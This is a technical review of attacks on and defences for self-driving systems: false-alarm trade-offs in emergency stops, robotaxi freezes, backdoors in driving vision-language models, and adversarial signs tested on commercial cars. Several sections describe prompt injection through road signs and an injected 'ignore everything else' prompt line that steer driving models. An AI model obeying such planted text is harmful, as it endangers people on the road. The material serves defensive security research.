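Suppose a checker wrongly triggers an emergency stop in one frame out of a million. At ten frames a second, that is one needless stop every 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours of driving. Someone who drives an hour a day would experience one about once a month. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, each on the road for ten hours a day, would have about 1,440 a day.

The false alarm rate applies to each decision, so a checker that decides 100 times a second, as often as OpenPilot updates its controls, would raise a false alarm about every 2.8 hours even if it did so only once in a million decisions. Ranjbar and colleagues report that INDRA, a learned system for detecting intrusions on the car's internal network, caught more than 80 percent of many types of attack with a false alarm rate below 1 percent. That may be good enough for sending reports to a security team, but even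 a rate of 0.1 percent would be far too high for stopping the car, since one check a second would cause a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

A milder response reduces the harm from a false alarm. Releasing the throttle for a doubtful obstacle delays the car by a few seconds, while an unexpected hard stop can cause a rear-end collision. But if the obstacle is real, delaying braking uses up stopping distance, so a mild response is safe only while the car still has ample room to stop.

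Engineers also can't easily tell afterwards whether an intervention was needed, because stopping the car prevents any accident that might have followed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* mentions one solution from simulation research, recording runs without the monitor and then replaying them with it switched on. The recording shows whether a collision would have occurred. Engineers can't do the same on a public road, where they would have to let the car continue towards the obstacle.

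### Stopping the car as an attack

If a car stops whenever its perception is uncertain, anyone who can cause that uncertainty can stop the car. The false lidar obstacles described earlier could do this, as could an object that makes two sensors disagree. A pedestrian can already stop one robotaxi by standing in front of it. The larger risk is that one trigger could stop many cars at once, because they run the same software with the same fallback.

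GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that a substation fire in San Francisco in December 2025 cut power and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had programmed its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns, but many froze instead, which is their response to situations they can't interpret.

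The cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day, for a total of at least 50 hours. Remote operators can normally help a stuck car, but there were too many requests. People had to remove about 60 cars by hand. One robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another held up the crew on its way to the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on those calls.

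The cause was accidental, but an attacker could exploit the same weaknesses. One trigger affected cars across the city, and recovery depended on a limited number of people. Fallbacks would be harder to exploit if cars could resume driving without an operator once the cause had gone, and if the company had enough staff to handle many stops at once. Because cars must still be able to stop, these measures can reduce the damage from an attack but can't rule one out.

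Where a car stops also matters. In November 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Engadget, 2026) reported that cars had blocked flooded junctions and that Waymo had suspended its service in the city. In the same month, a Waymo robotaxi stopped on railway tracks in San Diego as the barriers came down. According to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, two passengers got out before the empty car reversed through a barrier. Nobody was hurt, and the city's transit operator was still investigating why the car had stopped there. If a fallback treats every location as a safe place to stop, an attacker could trigger it somewhere dangerous.

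The cars in San Francisco had stopped when they should have driven on, but making cars less willing to stop has its own risk. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, including one in which a robotaxi tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company then recalled its cars to update their software because of problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic.

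## Do the patterns still work when one large model does the driving?

An end-to-end model turns sensor data directly into a path or driving commands, so it doesn't have to pass a list of objects from perception to planning. Patterns that inspect such a list can't work without one. A separate emergency brake or a limit on commands can stay, because neither depends on the list.

### From pixels to a path

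In the modular stack, the detector D passes a list of objects in the sensor data x to the planner P:

path = P(objects), with objects = D(x)

An engineer can read this list, sign it or compare it with lidar data. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) explains that the parts of an end-to-end model exchange latent features instead. These are arrays of numbers whose meaning emerges during training, and no rule specifies which of them represent a pedestrian.

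Vision-language-action models also process text. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) and *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describe how one of them, NVIDIA's Alpamayo, drives:

1. Software prepares the images from several cameras, the car's recent movement and a text prompt.
2. A vision-language model writes a short explanation that links a driving decision to its causes, such as slowing down to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead.
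3. A second network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them into values for acceleration and curvature. It draws on the internal state of the first model.
4. Software converts these values into a path.

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) cites NVIDIA's 2026 announcement of Alpamayo, a family of open-source models and tools for developing self-driving vehicles. The announcement doesn't show that customers' cars run Alpamayo. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues name Tesla as the best example of the move to camera-only, end-to-end driving, but the Tesla document they cite is from 2022.

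### What each group of patterns loses

| Patterns | What they rely on | With an end-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| Signing and provenance | Known files and known training data | Signing still works, but much of the data comes from outside the company |
| Adversarial training | An error to train against | Has to target the final path |
| Patch certificates | One correct label | A path has no single correct value |
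| Sensor comparison | A separate result from each sensor | Needs its own detectors outside the model |
| Path checker | A proposed path and independent obstacle data | Still possible if the model outputs a path |
| Isolation, command limits, independent braking | Control over access to the brakes, and a second sensor | Still possible |

A carmaker can sign a vision-language model just as it signs a small detector, but checking the model's training data is much harder. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI*, note that language models learn from uncurated internet data, which a carmaker neither collected nor labelled. The carmaker could still screen the driving data it adds.

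Recent backdoor triggers resemble ordinary features of a street. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections, *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses graffiti and switches between languages, and *FIGhost* (2025) uses fluorescent ink on traffic signs. In one *FIGhost* example, the attacker wants the model to answer that a speed limit sign isn't there and that the road is safe. The false answer then comes with a plausible explanation, so a reviewer who reads it may not notice the error.

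Hardening the model also becomes more complicated. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) argues that training each internal module against its own errors may not make the whole model more robust, because the modules have different objectives and planning strongly influences the final path. Patch certificates are also harder to apply, because they require the same label under every mask and a path consists of continuous numbers that can shift slightly with each mask. A designer would first have to decide how large a shift is harmless.

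Combining sensors inside the model is a poor substitute for comparing them. Sahu and colleagues attacked two end-to-end drivers, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. Both combine camera and lidar data. The attacks blurred the camera images, distorted them with coloured strips or added ghost objects, and left the other sensors alone. The researchers measured the results with CARLA's driving score:

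driving score = route completed (in percent) × infraction penalty

A car that completes half the route and hits one vehicle scores 50 × 0.6 = 30. In the worst case, the attacks reduced the score by 99 percent, even though the lidar data were correct. The model had learned to combine the sensors, but no separate rule made it stop when they disagreed. The test used only one 1,130-metre route, so the drop could differ elsewhere.

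Sahu and colleagues point out that many existing detectors of such attacks need bounding boxes or classification scores, which end-to-end models don't provide. Their detector works outside the model, comparing overlapping views from three cameras and two successive moments. They report that it was faster and more accurate than earlier methods. However, they trained it on labelled examples of the same three attacks. They argue that adaptive attacks may be impractical against a system running in real time.

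### Can the model's explanation serve as a check?

Alpamayo's written explanation could partly replace the missing object list. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested this idea by disturbing a driving model's sensor data in eight ways, across almost 16,000 comparisons. The path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the disturbance changed the explanation, and 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same.

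A monitor on the road could not repeat this comparison, because it has no undisturbed version of the same scene. It could compare explanations from one moment to the next, but they also change for good reasons, such as a light turning red. Even the smaller average error is a concern, because 4.1 metres sideways would put the car in the next lane.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues found a much weaker connection between explanation and path when they corrupted Alpamayo's text input. Some large path errors came with little change in the explanation, and some changed explanations had hardly any effect on the path. The two studies disturbed different inputs, so both results may be right. A monitor that reads explanations might therefore detect a disturbed camera but miss a corrupted command.

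### Signs that give orders

A self-driving car has to obey some of the text it sees. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three signs that all read "TURN RIGHT". The first directs the car around a roadblock, the second has nothing to do with its route, and the third was placed by an attacker to send it off a cliff. The model has to follow the first sign and ignore the other two, so a rule to obey all text or to ignore all of it would fail.

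A conventional sign classifier largely avoids this problem because it can only choose from a fixed list of signs, which doesn't include a handwritten "proceed". A vision-language model can read any sign, which helps at roadworks but also lets an attacker put written instructions into the part of the system that makes decisions.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tests such signs on DriveLM, a driving agent that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera images and then chooses an action. In one scene, the car is waiting at a crossing while people walk across. The attacker's sign is meant to make it drive or turn.

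With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the agent chose the attacker's action in 81.9 percent of tests on images that the researchers had not used to design the signs, compared with 2.1 percent without a sign. With InternVL, an open model, the rate was 51.3 percent, but much of that was ordinary error, since the agent chose the same action 33.1 percent of the time without a sign.

The researchers also tested printed signs with a small robot vehicle whose path was blocked by another robot. GPT-4o chose to proceed in 87.8 percent of cases when the sign was on the blocking robot and 92.5 percent when it was off to the side, compared with 4.3 percent without a sign. In one case, it mentioned the collision risk in its explanation but interpreted the sign to mean that going forward was safe.

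Burbano and colleagues based these rates on photographs taken in different positions and lighting, so the rates measure the model's commands rather than crashes. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model from 2024, so a newer model or one trained for driving might respond differently. The wording of a sign mattered more than its colours. A defence that searches for strange pixel patterns is unlikely to help, because the sign is ordinary, readable text. Burbano and colleagues suggest text filters and safety training but did not test either.

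Chang and colleagues tested a defence that splits the work among three models. One reports any instructions in the scene, another determines whether to follow them or the user's request, and the third plans the action. Across seven vision-language models, misleading text succeeded in at most 3.3 percent of cases. Six of the seven followed helpful text at least 90 percent of the time, but the seventh, DeepSeek, did so only 38 percent of the time.

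The judging step is essential. When the researchers used only the model that reports instructions, the success rate of misleading text against Google's Gemini rose from 5.5 to 36 percent, because the system read the text better but had no step to assess it. The main tests involved editing images and handling household objects, so it is unclear whether the defence would be accurate or fast enough on a road.

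This defence restores an interface that the single-model design had removed. The first model's report is a short text that an engineer can log, compare with a map or check against a list of permitted instructions.

### Corrupted commands

Text can also reach the model directly, through the prompt, a voice command or the navigation system. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) inserted a sentence into a driving model's prompt that told it to ignore everything else, and reported "complete behavioral collapse". By contrast, Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that Alpamayo largely ignored malicious instructions written in clean text.

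It was more sensitive to spelling. The researchers corrupted harmless text with random capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters, as faulty speech recognition might. They ran Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, on 50 simulated scenes in which each decision affected what the model saw next. They counted an attack as successful if the car's average deviation from its reference route over a period exceeded its deviation with clean text by a set amount. Attacks succeeded in 72 percent of scenes with Alpamayo 1 and 48 percent with Alpamayo 1.5.

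In a separate test on recorded scenes, the attacker could try many spellings and keep the most effective, but changed the path in only 33.6 and 11.5 percent of cases. The two tests measured success differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A test on recorded scenes also misses how small errors can add up when the car acts on them. Not every successful attack caused a crash. Two runs with clean text can differ by chance, so some of the measured deviation may not come from the spelling.

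Some corrupted inputs made the model write much longer explanations. Computing time rose in proportion to their length, so an attacker could delay the path without changing it. The fallback should therefore take over if no new path arrives by a set deadline.

To defend against the attacks, the researchers cleaned the text with fixed rules that removed odd characters and matched misspelled words to a small vocabulary. For the older model, this cut the overall success rate of attacks on the explanation from 83.6 to 42.8 percent in the recorded scenes. They did not test an attacker who knew the rules.

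A stricter version of the Firewall pattern could work better on the model's text input than on camera input. If the car needs only a fixed prompt and a few navigation commands, an engineer can list every permitted text and have the firewall reject the rest. An attacker could still choose a wrong command from the list, such as a left turn instead of a right, but could no longer vary the spelling.

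### Checks that stay outside the model

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) show what a simple outside check can do in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*. They tested three open-source driving agents (TCP, NEAT and Rails) against printed-style patches in the CARLA simulator. The attacker knew each agent's model weights but not the rest of its software.

In TCP and NEAT, the model proposes a series of points for the car to follow. A rule compares their direction with the direction of the next GPS target on the route. In simplified form, it is

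steering direction = θₘ if |θₘ − θ_g| ≤ k, otherwise θ_g

where θₘ is the model's direction, θ_g is the direction of the GPS target and k is the largest difference allowed. A feedback controller then turns the result into steering commands.

The patches misled the models, but neither car left its lane. When the researchers switched off TCP's rules, the same attack succeeded. NEAT still steered correctly without its rules, probably because of its controller. The GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 percent of locations in the simulated town, but an attack might work in up to 70 percent.

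Stopping attacks worked on all three agents because a car can stop without turning away from its GPS target. The rule also assumes that the GPS position is correct, so an attacker who fakes satellite signals could make it overrule a model that is steering properly. The patches were designed to fool only the models, so these tests don't show how well the rules would work against an attacker who knew about them.

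The lidar checker from Perception Simplex could also work with an end-to-end model, with one change. Without an object list to compare with its own obstacles, it could test the proposed path directly and intervene if

‖p(t) − oᵢ‖ < r for any time t and any obstacle i

where p(t) is the car's planned position at time t, oᵢ is the measured position of a stationary obstacle and r is a safety margin. This requires a model that outputs a path. If it outputs only steering and throttle, as Rails does, the checker has to predict the path itself from the car's speed and steering.

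It also requires a measurement that the model didn't produce. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe Tesla as deliberately leaving out lidar and radar. In such a car, a separate checker would have to use the same cameras as the driving model, so one altered object could cause errors in both.

### Fewer places to attack, or fewer places to check?

One argument for end-to-end models is that they have no object list for an attacker to tamper with. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack that inserted noise at the connections between modules and let the errors accumulate until the planned path was badly wrong. A model without those connections would not be vulnerable to that attack. But the attacker needed full access to the system, and someone with that access could attack it in many other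 ways.

The attacks on signs and spelling also show that a vision-language model gives attackers new ways to interfere with the system. *UniAda* (2026) shows that the older method, altering camera images, is still possible. Its barely visible changes caused steering errors of more than 3.5 degrees on 96.3 percent of the images tested, though errors on images alone don't show whether a car would leave its lane.

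The opposing argument is that separate modules limit the damage from an attack. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* makes this argument because a vision-language model processes sensor data and driving decisions in the same internal representation. Wong and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested the same model and the same patch with and without the rules. Their result supports keeping checks outside the model, which a carmaker can do even if it removes every interface inside the model.

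Zeng and colleagues' own attack complicates both arguments. It makes barely visible changes to camera images and targets the Transformer, a type of neural network that many driving models now use. The attack substantially degraded both single-model drivers and end-to-end systems divided into specialised modules. Dividing a system into modules may therefore offer little protection if the modules depend on the same kind of network and receive the same altered image. The modular systems in this test were trained end to end, so the result is weaker evidence about the traditional stack with its hand-written rules.

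Both positions lack the most important evidence, a test in which a modular and an end-to-end driver are trained on the same data, have the same sensors and outside checks, and face an attacker who adapts to each. Without such a test, a difference in attack success rates could come from the training data, the sensors or the checks instead of the architecture.

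## What do tests on whole driving systems and commercial cars show?

An altered stop sign injures someone only if several things go wrong in a row. A car has to come across the sign, the model has to misread it, the mistake has to survive tracking and sensor fusion, the car has to do something unsafe as a result, and someone has to be in the way. The probability of harm is therefore a product:

P(harm) = P(A) × P(F | A) × P(S | A, F) × P(U | A, F, S) × P(H | A, F, S, U)

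Here A means that a car encounters an attack, F that the attack fools the model, S that the error persists through the later software, U that the car acts unsafely, and H that someone gets hurt. Each factor covers only the cases in which all the earlier events happened.

### Why halving one factor may not halve the harm

If a million cars each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of meeting an altered stop sign, there will be about 1,000 such encounters a year. The table shows, with invented numbers, what happens in these encounters before and after engineers add a defence that halves the model's error rate.

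| | No defence | Defence, other factors unchanged | Defence that removes only brief errors | Same defence, twice as many altered signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters per year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Model errs | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Error survives | 20% | 20% | 36% | 36% |
| Car acts unsafely | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Someone gets hurt | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Injuries per year | 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

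The engineers hope to halve injuries, as the second column shows, assuming that the errors the defence removes are as dangerous as the ones it leaves.

Halving a model's error rate may not halve injuries. Suppose the model errs 500 times a year without the defence. Of these errors, 250 last for only a few images, and the tracker compensates for all but 10 of them. The other 250 last longer, and 90 get past the tracker. If the defence removes only the brief errors, the model's error rate halves, but 90 of the original 100 errors that got past the tracker remain, so injuries fall by only a tenth.

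An attacker can also respond to the defence. Someone who notices that half of the altered signs no longer work could put up twice as many, which would raise the number of injuries to 9. The defence might instead discourage people from trying, and injuries would then fall by more than the engineers expected. A test of the model alone can't show which will happen.

Attackers can also account for the later factors. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe SysAdv, a 2023 attack design that considers the car's braking, steering and sensor positions. With this knowledge, the attack's success rate rose by about 70 percent.

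Multiplying results from separate experiments is also risky because the experiments may cover different situations. For example, the product of a miss rate measured at 5 metres and a tracking result measured at 40 metres doesn't apply at either distance. A test of the whole system avoids this problem because all the factors come from the same drive.

### Few studies follow an attack to the end

Of the 53 papers that Shen and colleagues reviewed, 48 present new attacks and only 8 present new defences. System-level tests are much rarer in this research than in related fields. Similar reviews found such tests in all attack studies on drones and 94 percent of those on speech recognition. They are rarer in self-driving research partly because a test vehicle costs about $250,000 and most attacks aim to crash it.

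The review also found no attacks aimed directly at prediction or planning, and none that tried to delay or stop a component. At least one delaying attack has appeared since. SlowTrack, published in 2024, fills the camera image with fake objects so that tracking takes too long. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, it caused crashes in 95 percent of tests.

SlowTrack is one of the 21 papers in the taxonomy. Eighteen of them concern cars and three drones. Most of the tests took place in simulators. Thirteen papers describe attacks on perception, seven describe attacks on end-to-end models, and one describes an attack on a model that controls speed in congested traffic. Only one of the 21 papers reports crashes into pedestrians.

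The taxonomy leaves out papers that reported no system-level failure, so its 21 papers show that attacks can cause such failures but not how often they do. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also found little research into why some attacks on a model have no effect on the vehicle, which would be especially useful for defenders to know. The final version of the taxonomy came out in June 2026, but its literature search ended in January 2024.

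These papers also give little information about how likely an attack is. Most assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and only four do not. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues consider attacks that need this knowledge less realistic unless the model leaks or the attacker has a close copy. Many of the papers don't state clearly what the attacker can do or know.

### Stop signs that a simulated car remembered

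The simulation by Shen and colleagues shows how a model's error can fail to affect the car's braking. They reproduced three attacks that use printed patterns to hide a stop sign from the model: ShapeShifter, RP₂ and Seeing Isn't Believing (SIB). The simulated car approached a junction at 10 to 30 mph in different light and weather.

All three attacks looked strong when the researchers tested the detector alone. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90 percent of images taken within 10 metres. RP₂ and SIB each hid it in 50 consecutive images at 10 mph.

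Yet RP₂ and SIB never made the car cross the stop line illegally, and ShapeShifter succeeded only at 10 mph. The car had usually detected the sign from farther away, before the attack began to work, and its tracker kept the sign in memory afterward. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attack could hide an object from the detector in up to 98 percent of images without affecting tracking.

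Speed affects whether an attack works because a tracker drops an object only after it has gone undetected for a certain time. A car covers the last 10 metres in 2.2 seconds at 10 mph but in 0.7 seconds at 30 mph, so the attack has more time at the lower speed to hide the object until the tracker drops it. At 30 mph, a car also has to start braking before it is 10 metres away, so an attack that works only at close range comes too late.

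How far these results apply to real cars depends on the simulator and the tracker. The researchers compared the simulated detections with those from 20 drives past a real altered sign and found an average correlation of 0.75. This is evidence that the simulator's images are realistic, but not that the rest of the simulated car is. The tracker used settings recommended in another paper, and a manufacturer might choose a tracker that drops undetected objects sooner.

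### Altered signs in front of commercial cars

Researchers have tested commercial cars since at least 2019. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. The attack used altered speed limit signs and required no knowledge of the car's software, and the paper reports consistent success in realistic driving. A demonstration on one system can prove that an attack is possible, but other cars may react differently.

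In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four of these five car models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they did not reveal which four they tested or which results belong to which car.

Wang and colleagues selected three published attacks that hide signs and had already worked on models other than the ones they were designed for. These were RP₂, SIB and an attack they call FTE, which came from a 2022 paper that reported success against an unidentified commercial car. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the designers. In their own tests on the original models, the rebuilt versions did about as well as the published ones, and SIB did better.

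The researchers did not have access to the cars' software, so they designed each pattern on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped it would also fool the cars. They attached the patterns to a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign on the roof of a car park, and drove each car past at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

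Each car recognised one or both of the signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector. The researchers tested each combination three times.

| Car | Signs it recognises | Combinations tested | Combinations that hid the sign | Remembers signs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 | No |
| C2 | Stop, speed limit | 12 | 2 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

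Only two combinations worked, for a success rate of 6.7 percent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent against unfamiliar models. FTE, the attack with the best published results, failed on all four cars.

The two successful attacks both hid the stop sign from C2 every time. One was RP₂, which had fooled unfamiliar models in only 18.9 percent of cases in its original paper. An attack with a low average success rate can therefore still work every time on a particular car.

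An attack that failed in all three attempts may still work sometimes. If it worked half the time, it would still fail three times in a row one time in eight. Wang and colleagues explain that 30 attempts per combination would take at least ten hours per car, and that changing light over that time would affect the results.

They also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all cars sold by the five brands on their list, although they tested only one model from each of four brands. Other models from the same brand may have different cameras or software.

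The success rate combines the chance that the model errs with the chance that the error reaches the dashboard. It doesn't show whether a car would have driven through a junction, because a person was driving and could see the sign.

### What a car gains by remembering signs

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that three of the cars kept signs in memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, and hid the sign for up to a minute. When they drove past the spot, C2, C3 and C4 still reacted as though the sign were there. Ordinary trackers keep an object for at most about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

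To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could otherwise detect and store it. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough to store a sign, and let fᵢ be the attack's success rate in stretch i. In simplified form, Wang and colleagues calculate

P(sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

A fake sign has to fool the car only once, after which the car stores it:

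P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m)

If both attacks succeed half the time in each of five stretches, the hidden sign stays hidden through all five in 3 percent of approaches, while the fake sign appears at least once in 97 percent. The usual measure, the average success rate over all images, would be 50 percent for both attacks.

Wang and colleagues applied this calculation to printed signs and public detectors, at speeds of 25 to 35 mph. In the table, the known model is the one each attack was designed for, and the figures for unfamiliar models are averages over six other models.

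| Attack | Known model, average over images | Known model, with memory | Unfamiliar models, average over images | Unfamiliar models, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

With memory, RP₂ and FTE surprisingly do better against unfamiliar models than against the models they were designed for. The figures for unfamiliar models are averages, so a few models that miss the sign at every distance could raise them even if the attack never works on the others. The cars differed in a similar way, since two attacks always fooled C2 and none fooled the other cars.

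The calculation treats success in one stretch as independent of success in the next. But the sign, model and light stay the same, so an attack that works in one stretch will often work in the next. The real chance of hiding a sign may therefore be higher than the calculated one.

The car's speed also affects how often an attack succeeds. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 50 metres and needs one second to store it, and an attack has an 80 percent chance of hiding the sign during each second. At 30 mph the approach lasts 3.7 seconds, and the sign stays hidden in 44 percent of approaches. At 5 mph it lasts 22 seconds, and the figure drops to 0.7 percent. The slow speed in the car park may therefore have made the cars look safer than they would be on a road. In the simulation by Shen and colleagues, driving slowly helped the attacker, because that tracker dropped signs after a certain time.

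### Protection that nobody planned

The memory is probably meant to help the driver. A new speed limit applies only after the car has passed the sign, and a stop sign matters until the car reaches the junction. Wang and colleagues call the design unexpected and link it to these needs. They don't mention any manufacturer that introduced it as a security measure.

The memory could still protect a car against attacks that hide signs. Even an unreliable defence would be useful, because it would have to expose the sign for only one short stretch of the approach, and the car would then remember it.

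The tests on the four cars don't prove that memory provided this protection. Two attacks fooled C2, which remembered signs, while none of the six combinations fooled C1, which didn't. The cars also had different detectors, and a pattern designed on YOLOv5 may not work on another manufacturer's model. Map data can't explain the results, because the signs stood temporarily on a roof and no map could have included them. Isolating the effect of memory would require testing the same car with its memory switched on and off, which an outsider can't do.

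Memory also makes fake signs more dangerous. In the calculations, SIB's fake stop sign appeared in 87.6 percent of approaches with the known model and 64.2 percent with unfamiliar models. Even a simple attack can do well against a car with memory. Adding a design for different distances to RP₂ raised its average success over images by 22 percent, but its estimated success against a car with memory rose only from 98.2 to 100 percent. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the commercial cars.

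If the car had to watch a sign for longer before storing it, it would have fewer chances to store any sign, fake or real. This would make it harder for an attacker to plant a fake sign but easier to hide a real one. If the attack succeeds in 50 percent of stretches, going from five stretches to two would cut the share of approaches in which a fake sign appears from 97 to 75 percent, but raise the share in which a real sign stays hidden from 3 to 25 percent. The safer setting depends on the sign and the road. Missing a stop sign can cause a collision at the junction, while a fake one can make a car brake in front of traffic that doesn't expect it.

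A pattern based on this idea would need to state that drawback in its consequences field and specify what the car does when later images contradict the stored sign. If an attack makes a 30 mph sign look like an 80 mph sign only at a distance, a car that keeps its first reading will be wrong, while one that accepts the latest reading will correct itself. If the attack works only at close range, the opposite is true.

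### Have security patterns themselves been tested?

These studies test attacks and particular designs, so they don't show whether engineers who use security patterns build safer systems than those who don't. The broadest review of research on patterns is *Systematic Literature Review of Security Pattern Research* (2021), from Washizaki's group. Its search returned 484 papers published between 1992 and 2017, and the reviewers kept 240. They excluded papers that only proposed a pattern.

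Even in this selection, the reviewers called the evaluation of patterns in use "an immature research area". Researchers who evaluated a pattern at all often used a single case study or example. The papers included more than 230 different patterns, but fewer than a third of the papers mentioned specific vulnerabilities or threats.

The review lists 16 papers under security measurement, about 7 percent of the total. One, by Heyman and colleagues, rates whether each part of a pattern's description is missing, minimal or satisfactory. Others sort patterns into levels of quality or check which threats the patterns address. Most of the 16 do not measure resistance to attack. A 2012 paper by Varela-Vaca and colleagues comes closer to measuring risk, because it includes the number of attacks per year, the cost of each attack and the cost of the solution, but it deals with business processes rather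 than vehicles.

An example can show that a pattern is usable, but not that it helped, because the engineers might have chosen the same solution or a better one without it. To find out, researchers would have to give every team the same requirements, give only some teams a catalogue of patterns, and then let independent attackers test the results. The review's conclusions mention no such experiment, but its search predates most of the work on patterns for machine learning, so someone may have run one since.

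Tests on vehicles come closer to evaluating security patterns, but they compare individual controls. The VLPD and OpenPilot experiments measured results with and without particular defences, and Shen's vehicle test of LD3 compared stopping positions under three settings. None of these tests shows how another team's implementation of the same pattern would perform.

A controlled test of one pattern would be feasible. Suppose 10 percent of attacks on an undefended car succeed, and engineers want to know whether a pattern halves that rate. By a standard calculation, they would need about 435 runs with the pattern and 435 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Wang and colleagues took a little over two hours for 42 runs per car, so 870 runs at the same pace would take more than 40 hours, though a simulator could do them much faster.

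The runs would have to include many different attacks, because repeating one print 435 times would show only how the car responds to that print. The attackers should also know which pattern they face. Several teams should build the pattern independently, since otherwise the test would measure one team's skill.

### What a quiet road can and cannot prove

Evidence from public roads could show how often cars are attacked, which laboratory tests can't measure. The incidents described earlier, such as the crash in Tempe, the frozen robotaxis in San Francisco and Waymo's recall, don't help much because none was reported to have been caused by an attack. They therefore don't show how cars cope with someone who causes errors on purpose.

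An attack might also be hard to recognize afterwards. If a car misses a stop sign with stickers on it, an investigator may take the miss for an ordinary detection error and the stickers for ordinary vandalism. To distinguish an attack from an accident, she would need the camera images, the exact model version and the sign itself, so that she could test whether removing the stickers restores the detection. If someone has cleaned or replaced the sign by then, she may not be able to tell.

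A record may therefore show no known attacks because nobody tried, because attackers tried and failed, or because attacks succeeded without anyone recognising them. Only failed attempts are evidence that a defence works. For example, two fleets could each report no injuries from attacks in a year, although one has no defences and met no altered signs, while the other met 1,000 and coped with all of them. Only the second fleet has shown that it can withstand an attack.

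If every attack on a defence has failed, the strength of that evidence depends on how many attacks were tried. After ten independent failed attacks, the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. It takes about 300 failed attacks to bring that limit down to 1 percent, and the limit can't be calculated if nobody counted the attempts.

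Manufacturers could collect part of this evidence. A car could report each sign that it read differently from the map or from other cars in the fleet, and a crew could inspect a sample of these signs for stickers or paint. That would give a rough count of attack attempts, including those that caused no harm. The count would miss an altered sign that every car misread in the same way and that did not appear on the map.

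Confidentiality makes it harder to learn from attacks that researchers have already found. Wang and colleagues reported their results to all four manufacturers, including the maker of C2. But C2 remains anonymous, so owners cannot tell from the study whether they have the vulnerable car, and other researchers cannot buy the same model to test whether an update has fixed it.
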